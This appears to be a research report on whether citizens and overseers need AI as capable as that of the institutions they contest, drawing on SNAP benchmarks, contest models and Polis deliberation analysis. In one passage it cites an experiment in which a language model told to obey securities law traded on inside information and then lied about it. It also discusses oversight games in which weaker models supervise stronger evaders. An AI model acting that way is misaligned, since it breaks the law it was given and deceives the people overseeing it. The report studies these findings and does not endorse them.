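# How capable the AI tools of citizens and overseers need to be

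## Two views of how much capability is enough

Public agencies and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence to decide claims, set prices, grant loans and answer complaints. The people affected by those decisions also use AI, to find out what a rule means for them or to draft an appeal. Overseers use AI too, meaning the regulators, auditors, courts, journalists and watchdog groups that check an institution from outside. Some people think citizens and overseers can do nearly all of this work with a cheap or slightly old model. Others think anyone who contests an institution needs a model as strong as the institution's own.

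Someone in Ohio who has just lost a job and has $10,000 in savings might ask a chatbot whether they can still get SNAP, the US food assistance program. This is harder to answer than it looks because the rules vary by state. Federal rules set an asset limit of $3,000 for most people, but 37 states and the District of Columbia have dropped it for most applicants. Guarino's *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* lists the 13 states that still apply a limit, and Ohio is not among them. A wrong answer could stop an eligible person from applying. But nobody is trying to make the chatbot get it wrong, and the rule stays the same however capable the agency's software is.

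A bank supervisor is in a different position when the bank has handed its cash management and loan classification to AI. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), expect such systems to structure trades and classify credit in ways that minimize the capital the bank must hold while it takes on more risk. The bank usually cannot explain how its AI reached a decision, and profits when the supervisor misses something.

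### Why people propose these tools

Much of the case for giving citizens and overseers their own AI comes from a worry that people will lose influence over institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, buying, boycotting or striking, and because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That dependence gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert any, and it disappears if AI does the work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to invest in its citizens or keep their goodwill, much as oil-rich states can ignore populations they barely tax. People also become less able to steer institutions deliberately, because they have less money and leverage, and because an AI-run bureaucracy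 may be too complex for a human to review. Economic power brings political and cultural influence, so a loss in one area worsens losses in the others. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence even if no AI system seeks power, because institutions only have to follow their ordinary incentives.

Tools for citizens and overseers are meant to preserve the deliberate kind of steering. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing AI decisions may itself take AI, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would advocate faithfully for people and keep pace with the competition that pushes humans out. They acknowledge that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that it is hard to see how everyone could lose power unless AI systems pursue aims their owners do not share, and rates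 a concentration of power among a few humans as far more likely. But it supports a similar remedy for oversight, suggesting that many of the problems might go away if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption. Even someone who rejects the catastrophe can accept that a person facing an institution that does not need them has their formal rights and whatever help they can get in using them.

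### The case that cheap models suffice

The sufficiency view holds that most civic work has a fixed standard. Ohio's savings rule is the same whichever model reads it, and a summary of a planning document only needs to be faithful enough for a resident to act on. Once a model meets the standard, a stronger one adds little, and the standard does not rise when the agency upgrades its software. Cheap models also keep improving, so a task that only the best model could do last year becomes one that many models can do.

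Guarino's test of the same $10,000 question fits this well. In August and September 2025 he put it to 44 models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released over about 18 months. GPT-3.5 answered that the savings might make the person ineligible, which would mislead most applicants in most of the country. Models from mid-2024 said vaguely that some states had dropped their limit on savings. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, named the 13 states that still had one and gave the right advice. The test is better evidence that models are improving than of how fast, because it covers one question, chosen by someone who builds benefits tools, and an AI model did much of the analysis.

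Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is far broader, with 459 SNAP scenarios and grading criteria that policy experts validated. In the June 2026 study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1% at $1.89 per test. By October 12, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 67.6% at $0.03, roughly a sixtieth of the cost. Paying more did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $8.85 per test and scored 66.5%. The question counts in the June results add up to 230, which implies a standard error of about three points for scores in this range if each question is treated as pass or fail, so the three models are effectively tied.

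A tie at 67% is still not a pass. Vals AI concluded in June that no model was reliable enough to trust with benefits guidance. By October six models had crossed 70%, but the leader, Claude Opus 5, still fell 23 points short. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the most expensive model buys less than one might expect, which is narrower than what the sufficiency view needs. Models are not yet good enough for this task, so the view has to rely on the claim that they soon will be.

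Engineers make a similar argument about AI agents, programs that call other tools and carry out a task in several steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) criticizes the practice of sending every request to one large general-purpose model when the requests are comparatively simple. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones for long chains of reasoning, safety-critical judgment and the synthesis of very long texts. These exceptions should concern auditors because they cover a good part of an auditor's work.

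A model has less to do if a person will make the judgment. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to lower the barriers to public debate without replacing human choice with machine judgment. Cost also matters, because an excellent model helps few applicants if most cannot afford it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that AI could help ordinary people partly by making access to the law and to lawmaking cheaper. It warns, however, that one such scheme, in which automated systems contract with each other, could become uneconomic because of the cost of running the models.

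There is also a political argument for small systems. In *Civic AI*, Tang and Green propose many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off, and the University of Oxford's *Civic AI* page includes "enoughness" among the project's ideas. For three years, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has tuned a model that drafts emails on a laptop, and Tang believes 16 GB of memory is enough for anyone to do the same. Tang also argues that narrow models trained for one agreed use invent far less and are easier to audit, but offers no figures.

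Tang's best-known example has little to do with model strength. Tang (2026) describes how Taiwanese citizens deliberated, with AI support, on scam advertisements that impersonate real people. About 85% endorsed the core recommendations, and within a year such advertisements fell by 94%. Tang credits the decline to the citizens' voice rather than a smarter filter. This is an organizer's account of a before-and-after change. The recommendations also had to be enforceable to work, so the decline may have resulted more from rules than from AI of any size.

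### The case for matching the institution

On the parity view, the standard rises with the ability of the institution's model, so the overseer needs a model about as capable (a capability gap of about zero). An institution with something to lose will use the best model it can get to defend its interests, and the better that model is, the harder the overseer's task becomes. A tool that would have caught last year's method of reducing capital charges may miss this year's, and the bank can keep searching until it finds one that the tool misses. Danielsson and Uthemann add that fines and lost bonuses, which work on bankers, do not deter an algorithm. They cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model instructed to obey securities law traded on inside information anyway and then lied about it.

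Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that an overseer who stays a fixed number of months behind can still fall further behind in capability. If c(t) is the capability of the best model at time t and the overseer lags by L months, the gap is c(t) − c(t − L). This gap stays constant if capability rises linearly and grows if progress accelerates. The arithmetic is sound, but whether a growing gap matters depends on the task. It does no harm to someone whose question both models answer correctly, but it does harm in a contest if the outcome depends on relative strength.

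Overseers seem to be behind. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and authorities across 151 jurisdictions. According to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*, 40% of the 130 regulators surveyed were still exploring AI and 2% had reached the most advanced stage, while 40% of financial firms placed themselves in the two most advanced stages, scaling or transforming. PYMNTS adds that only 24% of authorities collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly describes the US government as trying to catch up with a handful of companies that hold most of the technical expertise.

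This evidence does not quite establish the parity view. The survey figures are self-reports about adoption, and a regulator that has barely begun to adopt AI may have access to the same model as the bank. Danielsson and Uthemann argue from incentives and report no trial in which a supervisor's model was tested against a bank's, so it remains unclear how much a weaker model would hamper the supervisor. They also doubt that most authorities could afford parity. They estimate that a high-functioning private AI engine costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and suggest that authorities work with vendors in their own jurisdiction instead.

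### Kinds of model, and how people measure capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so it loses the label as better models appear. An open-weight model has trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, that people can download and run on their own machines. A small model is a language model that can run on a single computer or a modest server. Memory is often the limit. Eight billion parameters at four bits each take up 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, while four hundred billion take up 200 GB, too much for one. A lagging model is months or years behind the frontier, whatever its size.

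People often confuse these categories. An open-weight model can be far too big for a laptop, and the best open-weight models have usually been some months behind the frontier. A small model can be brand new. A low price also doesn't mean that a model is small. Querying MiMo V2.6 Flash costs three cents per test, but a community would pay a different amount to run it privately.

Testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A combined index merges the results of many benchmarks into one number. Because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, an index is reasonably useful for comparing whole generations of models. It is a less reliable guide to how a model will do on a particular civic task. Kulveit and colleagues note that most benchmarks concentrate on quantifiable problems in science and mathematics, and an index omits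 whatever its benchmarks omit. On the SNAP questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% and the later GPT-6 Sol only 56.6%. Rankings also depend on how the test is set up. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of twelve when models had to answer at once, without a web search, but tenth when they could search and ask follow-up questions. With the same change, GLM 5.1 rose from eighth to fifth.

Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to score. *Building a SNAP LLM Eval*, by Propel, which makes software for benefits recipients, describes a model that takes an eligibility question literally and refuses to answer because the user has left out relevant facts. The refusal contains no errors but does not help the user. Benchmark questions also do not change in response to the model answering them, so a benchmark is a reasonable guide for the SNAP applicant but a poor one for the bank supervisor, whose opponent adapts.

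### Four advantages that are easy to confuse

A weaker model is only one possible reason why a citizen or regulator loses to an institution. The Financial Markets Group's *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability* attributes the authorities' disadvantage to private firms' expertise, computing resources and increasingly better data, and does not list a better model separately. It helps to distinguish between a better model, more computation, better access to records, and the legal power to compel an answer, all of which are more useful with skilled staff.

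A better model gets a better answer from the same material with the same effort. In the June SNAP study, twelve models with the same tools ranged from 44.8% to 68.1%.

More computation means longer reasoning, repeated attempts or many copies of a model working at once. A company that runs a model a thousand times over a contract can have an advantage over a customer who runs the same model once. Extra effort does not always improve results, though. Kimi K2.6 made about 58 web searches per SNAP question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 19 and scored 68.1%.

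People easily mistake access to records for intelligence. The average SNAP score was 28.2% when models answered immediately without searching. It rose to 52.7% when they could ask the applicant follow-up questions, and to 58.4% when they could also search the web. That 30-point gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models, although some of it may reflect the extra computation used in a longer conversation. The models often still lacked a document they needed, and all of them struggled with local office procedures that agencies do not publish. The bank supervisor faces a worse version of this problem, because the bank's AI systems may leave little record of how they reached a decision for the supervisor's model to read.

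Legal power determines whether a bank has to answer questions. A bank can decline to tell a journalist with a frontier model why it turned down a group of borrowers, but a supervisor with a lagging model can demand the file. Danielsson and Uthemann would go further and connect the authority's AI directly to the bank's, so that the authority could test how the bank's system responds. They call this technically straightforward, but a bank with something to hide would be unlikely to agree unless the law required it. The law can also restrict overseers. Financial authorities are often not allowed to share data with one another, and buying each of them a frontier model would not change that.

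## When a difference in capability decides the result

How much a stronger model helps depends on what counts as success. In a fixed-standard task, such as writing a will, the work only has to meet the standard, however well others do. The will must be valid and leave things to the right people. Once a model's work is reliably good enough, the task reaches saturation, meaning that a better model makes no noticeable difference. In a relative task, success means doing better than an opponent. When two companies negotiate a merger, for example, each wants the better terms, so if both switch to a stronger model at the same time, neither gains an advantage.

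*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes legal work that requires beating an opponent from legal work that doesn't. Effective estate planning doesn't, so competition between the parties can't cancel the savings from AI. The result of a lawsuit, however, often depends on whose lawyers are better. If AI makes both sides more productive, each has to do more and better work to get the same settlement, and clients may pay as much as before.

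Many tasks involve both meeting a fixed standard and beating competitors. A community group applying for a grant, for example, has to meet the eligibility rules and then outrank the other applicants. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) models contests of this kind. A cheap AI model may be good enough to help the group meet the eligibility rules but not to help it outrank the other applicants.

An opponent can also make a fixed standard harder to meet. The question of when a customer may cancel a contract has a right answer, but the company that wrote the contract may profit if the customer misreads it. Curl and colleagues report that merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016. They also cite the legal scholar John Coates, who considers the added length a valuable response to new legal risks, so length alone is poor evidence of trickery. Whatever the reason for the extra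 length, the reader's model has to process more text to answer the same question.

### What a lead is worth

The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, converts a lead into a chance of winning. If the opponent leads by D points, the weaker side wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a side that trails by 100 points has a 36% chance of winning, and a side that trails by 400 has a 9% chance. Only the difference enters the formula, so the odds don't change if both sides gain 300 points. The formula's constants, 10 and 400, are conventions from chess, as Engels, Baek and colleagues note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which applies the formula to weak AI systems supervising stronger ones.

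Elo has no separate term for how much strength matters in a given contest. The Tullock contest function does. The economist Gordon Tullock used it to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a prize such as a political favor. A side with strength a facing an opponent with strength b wins with probability

p = a^r/(a^r + b^r),

where r is decisiveness. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe contests with a low r as noisy. As r approaches zero the result becomes a lottery, and as r grows without limit the stronger side always wins. Multiplying both strengths by the same number changes nothing, a property that *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) sets out explicitly and that captures how progress on both sides cancels.

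A side with half its opponent's strength wins 41% of the time when r is 0.5, 33% when r is 1 and 11% when r is 3. The table also covers a small gap in strength and a very large one.

| Weaker side's strength, as a share of its opponent's | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 47% | 42% |
| 50% | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |

A small gap in capability barely lowers the chance of winning, even in a fairly decisive contest. The bottom row matters more for people who currently have no help. In a noisy contest, where r is 0.5, going from nothing to a tenth of the opponent's strength adds 24 percentage points, while going from half the opponent's strength to parity adds only 9. In a decisive contest, where r is 3, going from nothing to a tenth adds almost nothing, while going from half to parity adds 39 points. A cheap model can therefore be well worth buying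 when the contest is noisy, but a waste of effort when it is decisive.

Under this formula, a side that makes no effort is certain to lose. Debt collection in the United States fits this pattern. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York offers defendants a tick-box form, but one of the options is "laches", a defense based on the other side's unreasonable delay. A modestly capable model that explains the word and gets the form filed may help defendants more than any later upgrade would.

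However, the formula can underestimate the chances of a side that gives up. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) proposes an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. A side that does nothing then keeps some chance of winning, which Hirshleifer considers realistic where information is imperfect or the stronger side is tired or distracted. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The second side does best by making no effort, and still expects about 7% of the prize. A customer with a small complaint against a company that fears a precedent might reasonably make the same choice. A better AI model would change that choice only if it made fighting easy or effective enough to be worthwhile.

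Elo's formula for the chance of winning has the same form as Tullock's function. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses the fact that an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength. Tullock's function raises strength to the power r, so a player half as strong as the opponent is rated about 120 points lower when r is 1 and about 360 points lower when r is 3.

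They also trained hundreds of game-playing agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces, to measure how strength grows with resources. Playing strength rose with roughly the 0.88 power of model size and the 0.55 power of training computation. With the exponent for computation, an agent with twice the computation of its opponent would win about 59% of the time. In earlier work they cite on the board game Hex, an agent with twice the computation won about two thirds of the time, so the exponent varies between games. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player, close enough to expect a score of about 49% against it, and extra capability could not take them further. A relative task can therefore also reach saturation, if there is a best way to play and both sides have found it. These games have exact rules and hide nothing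 from either player, so their exponents can't be used to estimate r in a benefits appeal or a bank examination.

### What raises or lowers decisiveness

Clear rules lower r when they settle the outcome. Ohio has no savings limit for most SNAP applicants, so an agency's model cannot successfully argue that one of them has too much in savings. Chess also has clear rules, but the stronger player usually wins because the rules only govern how to play, and the result depends on skill. A rule that lets an official act "for good cause" leaves some room for skill, since a better model can find more arguments about what counts as good cause.

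Luck also lowers r. The result of an appeal may depend on which official hears it or whether a letter arrived in time. This randomness improves the weaker side's odds, but it also means that someone with a strong case can lose by chance.

The merits of a case can offset a difference in strength. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) models success in a lawsuit as depending on the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort. One way to do this is to multiply the plaintiff's term in Tullock's function by F, the defendant's fault, and the defendant's term by 1 − F. If F is 0.8, a plaintiff as strong as the defendant wins 80% of the time, which meets the paper's definition of justice as success in proportion to fault. A plaintiff with half the defendant's strength wins 74% of the time when r is 0.5 and 67% when r is 1, but only 33% when r is 3.

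In that model a strong enough opponent can overwhelm any case. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, doubt that courts work this way. They assume that part of every argument is sound and that the opponent can exploit the rest, so the quality of the arguments sets a minimum and a maximum for each side's chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that nine tenths of a plaintiff's argument is sound and only six tenths of the defendant's. The plaintiff then wins 65% of the time with equal spending and 45% when outspent ten to one. With r at 1 and no allowance for quality, being outspent ten to one would leave the plaintiff a 9% chance. The minimum exists only because Osório and Luppi assume it, but if they are right, someone with a good case can survive a very large capability gap. Their model also allows for a burden of proof, which favors the defendant even when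 the two sides argue equally well.

A floor of this kind presumably requires a neutral decider, meaning a judge, reviewer or official who settles the dispute, belongs to neither side and can recognize a sound argument. Curl and colleagues describe several ways in which US courts can limit the advantage a side gains from extra work. Judges often impose page limits, and they can appoint their own expert instead of listening to two hired ones, or appoint a "special master" to manage the exchange of documents. An overloaded decider gives less protection. Some state courts have responded to large numbers of debt cases by handing them to assistants or relaxing the standard of evidence, and a company that files thousands of well-formatted claims could benefit from both.

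Repeated rounds usually raise r, because luck averages out. A side that wins a third of single rounds wins a best-of-nine series only about 14% of the time. But repetition can help the weaker side when one success is enough. Suppose a bank tries twenty ways of understating its risk, and the supervisor's tool has a 90% chance of catching each one independently. The tool catches all twenty only 12% of the time, so the supervisor could miss something even with the better model.

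### Why one strength number is not enough

Both formulas require a number for each side's strength, and it is rarely clear how to get one. An AI model that scores 60% on a benchmark is not obviously twice as strong as one that scores 30%. Jia and colleagues treat each side's effort as the product of many inputs, such as different kinds of labor and capital, and an AI model would be only one of those inputs.

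General ability also carries over to some tasks better than to others. Engels and colleagues describe three stages in how skill at a task depends on general ability. Below some minimum, a model cannot do the task, and more ability makes no difference. Above it, skill rises with general ability, then levels off. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the results roughly followed this pattern, with no further improvement once models had found the winning strategy.

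The middle stretch can be steep or shallow. If four points of general rating add only one point of skill at a particular task, a general lead of 400 points is a lead of only 100 at that task, and the weaker side wins 36% of the time instead of 9%. Skill also depends on the role, so Engels and colleagues gave each model in their oversight games one rating as supervisor and another as evader.

They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. They suspect that some of the mismatch in their results arises because the ratings reflect what people like. A charming model may have a higher rating than one that reads a loan file more carefully. A single scale also works only if a model's strength is consistent from one opponent to the next. Rock, paper and scissors would all have the same Elo rating, which implies an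 even contest, although in any pairing of two different ones the same one always wins. Similarly, an overseer's model might do well against most banks but fail against one that uses an unfamiliar method.

### Five questions for sorting tasks

We can't tell from one number whether a difference in capability will decide the result, so it helps to look at the task. The five questions below are this report's own way of sorting tasks, and nobody has tested whether they predict results.

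1. Does anyone gain if the tool fails?
2. Can that party adapt to the tool?
3. Does success mean meeting a standard or beating an opponent?
4. Does a neutral decider check the result?
5. Who controls the evidence?

A task is cooperative if nobody gains from the tool's failure, and adversarial if another party gains and can act to cause it. Some parties would gain but can no longer act. A landlord may hope that a tenant misreads a lease, but cannot rewrite it after both have signed, so the tenant's model only has to be good enough to interpret that lease.

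The Ohio applicant's task is easy by most of these measures, because there is no opponent, the rule is fixed and the applicant's own bank statements are the evidence. But a neutral decider can catch only some of the chatbot's mistakes. If the chatbot wrongly encourages someone to apply, a caseworker will probably notice the error, but if it wrongly tells them not to apply, no official sees the case. The applicant therefore still needs an accurate model, though it doesn't have to be as capable as the agency's.

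The bank supervisor's task is hard in nearly every respect, because the bank gains from the supervisor's mistakes and can adapt. A fixed capital rule may set the standard, but catching a breach means overcoming the bank's attempts to hide it. A court might later review a penalty, but it won't look for violations the supervisor missed. The bank also creates most of the evidence, and the supervisor's legal power to demand files only partly makes up for that.

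A task can move from one class to another when the stakes rise. Suppose the Ohio agency later claims that it overpaid the applicant and asks for the money back. The rule on savings is the same, but the agency can now gain from a mistake in the applicant's defense, and it holds the case file. The new task is harder than the old one, but not as hard as the supervisor's, because a hearing officer may limit the agency's advantage.

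Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, changed in much the same way. Curl and colleagues write that its designers saw it as a cooperative exchange that would help people settle. But the side holding the documents wants to reveal as little as possible, and either side can use the process to run up the other's costs. One litigant printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to read. A trade association of civil defense lawyers, which has an interest in the matter, estimated that parties produce over a thousand pages for every page that appears at trial. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but the amount of material to search also grew greatly. Large companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million to $115 million per company between 2000 and 2008, although Curl and colleagues caution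 that the evidence is too limited to say how much of the increase was due to digitization.

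## Summarizing and grouping what people say

When a city asks residents about a traffic plan, it may get thousands of replies, and someone has to condense them into a few pages for councillors. Part of this work needs no language model. If the city really wants to know what people think, the task is cooperative, and a cheap model has a good chance of being enough for the rest.

### How Polis groups people by their votes

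Polis is an open-source program for large consultations. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's, but they can't reply to one another. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the program uses these votes to group participants. The program starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

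| | Close it to cars | Keep all the parking | Run later buses | Hold a weekly market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cleo | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dan | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ed | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fay | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

People in a large consultation rarely see every statement, so Polis replaces each missing vote with the average of the votes others cast on that statement. If Fay had not seen the statement about the market, Polis would enter 0.6 for her.

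Polis then reduces the table to a flat map using a standard method called principal component analysis. The method subtracts each column's average, then finds the combination of statements on which people differ most. This becomes the first axis, and the combination that accounts for most of the remaining difference becomes the second. Everyone wants later buses, so that column becomes all zeros and doesn't affect the map. The votes on cars and parking are exact opposites, so they merge into the first axis, with Ana, Ben and Cleo at 1.41 and Dan, Ed and Fay at −1.41. The second axis is the vote on the market, with supporters at 0.67 and opponents at −1.33. The first axis accounts for 69% of the variation in the votes and the second accounts for the rest.

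Next, a method called k-means clustering sorts people into groups so that each person is close to the center of their own group. Polis tries different numbers of groups, up to five, and picks the number that best separates the groups. With six people, it allows only two groups. The tightest split puts Ana, Ben and Cleo in one group and Dan, Ed and Fay in the other.

Finally, Polis looks for statements that every group supports. For each group g and statement c, it estimates the probability of agreement as

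P(g, c) = (1 + members of g who agree with c)/(2 + members of g who voted on c),

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Later buses score 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64, the market 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36, and closing the street 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.16. Now suppose twelve more people join and vote exactly as Ana did. Closing the street has the support of 15 people out of 18, but if the groups stay the same, its score rises only to 16/17 × 1/5 = 0.19. A large majority can't make a statement count as common ground while the other group rejects it.

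None of these steps involves reading the statements. Small and colleagues report that Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without changes, and that the same method could handle votes on pictures. They describe a consultation about Uber in Taiwan in which nearly 2,000 participants split into supporters and opponents, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. A better language model would not have changed that result.

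### What the grouping depends on

The map of the Uber debate was much rougher than the high street map, with its two axes capturing only about 28% of the variation in votes. Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) lists as open problems how to find a map and a set of groups that represent participants fairly. These are problems of mathematics and of deciding what counts as fair, so a larger language model alone doesn't solve them.

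The software's design also affects how it groups people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis consultations. Polis begins each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone in 112 consultations. The result matched the official number in 70, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, but the differences show that a finding such as "the public fell into two camps" can be partly a result of the software.

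If the organizer publishes the votes, a residents' group that wants to check an official report can run its own analysis on an ordinary computer. It can't confirm the report's groupings, even with a stronger model, because the published files leave out the intermediate steps of the official analysis.

Some views are also less likely to reach voters. Polis shows statements in a weighted random order that favors those with more agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejects, if the two are equally good at separating people. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software error gave all statements the same weight. In consultations that let in many new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of those available. Polis also drops most people who cast fewer than seven votes. In the Uber consultation, 1,238 participants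 remained after this step and the removal of some statements.

Organizers have more direct control. In the consultations Gelauff examined, they rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Much of this may be harmless, since rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that many were unclear or off topic rather than unpopular. Still, an agency that runs a consultation on its own conduct could gain by rejecting awkward statements, which would make the task adversarial. (A later section covers the separate problem of fake participants.) The published files record which statements the organizer rejected, so a watchdog could read those statements or sort them with a cheap model, but voters who never saw them cannot vote on them afterwards.

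### Where language models come in

A voting system doesn't sort long written replies by topic, spot two statements that make the same point in different words, or produce a readable report. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) considers using language models alongside Polis's voting system for this kind of work. The UK government's Consult tool sorts replies to public consultations into themes.

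Language models can also draft statements that a whole group might accept. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a given person would approve of a statement, and used its predictions to train another to write statements with broad approval. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafted statements from a small group's written opinions and revised them after the members criticized them. Models from 2024 are now lagging models, so this kind of drafting does not require today's frontier models.

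The resulting agreement may not mean much. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that language models are likely to produce generic statements that give an illusion of consensus and hide real conflicts of interest. Connor studied the Polis developers' public statements and press coverage, and did not measure how participants react. The Uber case partly answers Connor's concern, because compulsory insurance is specific enough to put into law. But a participant can propose something specific and let others vote it down, while a model trained to win approval may learn to write vague statements because they are less likely to be rejected. A more capable model might only be better at finding wording that nobody objects to.

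The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that it stopped using Polis after one trial. The program had reported consensus, but the statements had no substantive connection to each other. Polis had worked as designed, since it uses only votes, but the association wanted an agreement that people had reached by talking.

### How much model size matters

The broadest evidence on summaries comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025). To build their benchmark, DeliberationBank, they asked 3,000 people in the United States for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view, rated one summary on a five-point scale and compared it with another. They judged how well the summary represented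 their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Hiring people to rate every new summary would be slow and expensive, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on 3,600 of these responses to predict the ratings. On the remaining responses, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge, reached about 0.20, so training on relevant human ratings mattered more than general ability for this task.

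They used this judge to score summaries by 18 models. The table gives the scores for the six standard models in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family and for two OpenAI models of undisclosed size.

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 0.584 |
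| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.609 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 0.617 |
| GPT-5-Mini | not published | 0.622 |

One point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the best model's scores correspond to roughly 4.0 and the worst model's to roughly 3.4. Qwen3-32B, which can run on a modest server, and GPT-5 differ by less than a tenth of a point. Larger models don't consistently score higher. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the versions with 4 and 8 billion, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.593, below the one with 32 billion.

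This looks like saturation, but the judge may understate the difference. A model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to give middling scores, which narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad summaries. The judge also learned from summaries by five fairly large models, the smallest being Qwen3-32B, so it may miss mistakes that tiny models make. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the judge ranks models as people do, but only for those five. The rank correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.60 for how well a summary represents people.

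A study of health conversations used a different kind of test and found much larger differences between small models. Cheng, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Language Models with Iterative Text Refinement for Health Dialogue Summarization*, compared seven models of roughly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between pairs of summaries, and a model won only if Claude preferred its summary regardless of which was shown first. On 161 conversations from the researchers' own data, the smallest model never beat Gemini. Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, won 48% of the time and lost 34%. This task seems to require a minimum model size, and a laptop can run models above it.

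The same small model did worse on material with more medical jargon. On three samples of 100 simulated doctor-patient conversations, it won between 11% and 23% of comparisons, while Gemini won between 51% and 68%. It might also do worse on a planning inquiry full of engineering terms.

Cheng and colleagues narrowed this gap by having the same small model write several summaries, criticize and rewrite each one, then merge them. Llama-3.2-3B then won between 28% and 38% of comparisons on the three jargon-heavy samples and tied with Gemini on one of them. The method ran on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory and took about a minute per conversation at its slowest setting, which is fast enough for a report due next week. But it made Llama-3.2-1B worse on most of the data. That model sometimes replied to the speaker instead of summarizing the conversation, and extra computation helps only if the model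 can follow the instructions.

Four medical experts also compared summaries by Phi-3-Mini, another of the small models, with Gemini's on 30 conversations. All four preferred the small model's summaries more often, by 48% to 33% on average. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked the conversations so that an AI judge was evenly split, so the experts' percentages can't be generalized to the whole dataset. The comparison also doesn't cover the frontier models of 2026. A health conversation has only a couple of speakers, whereas a public consultation may contain hundreds of conflicting opinions.

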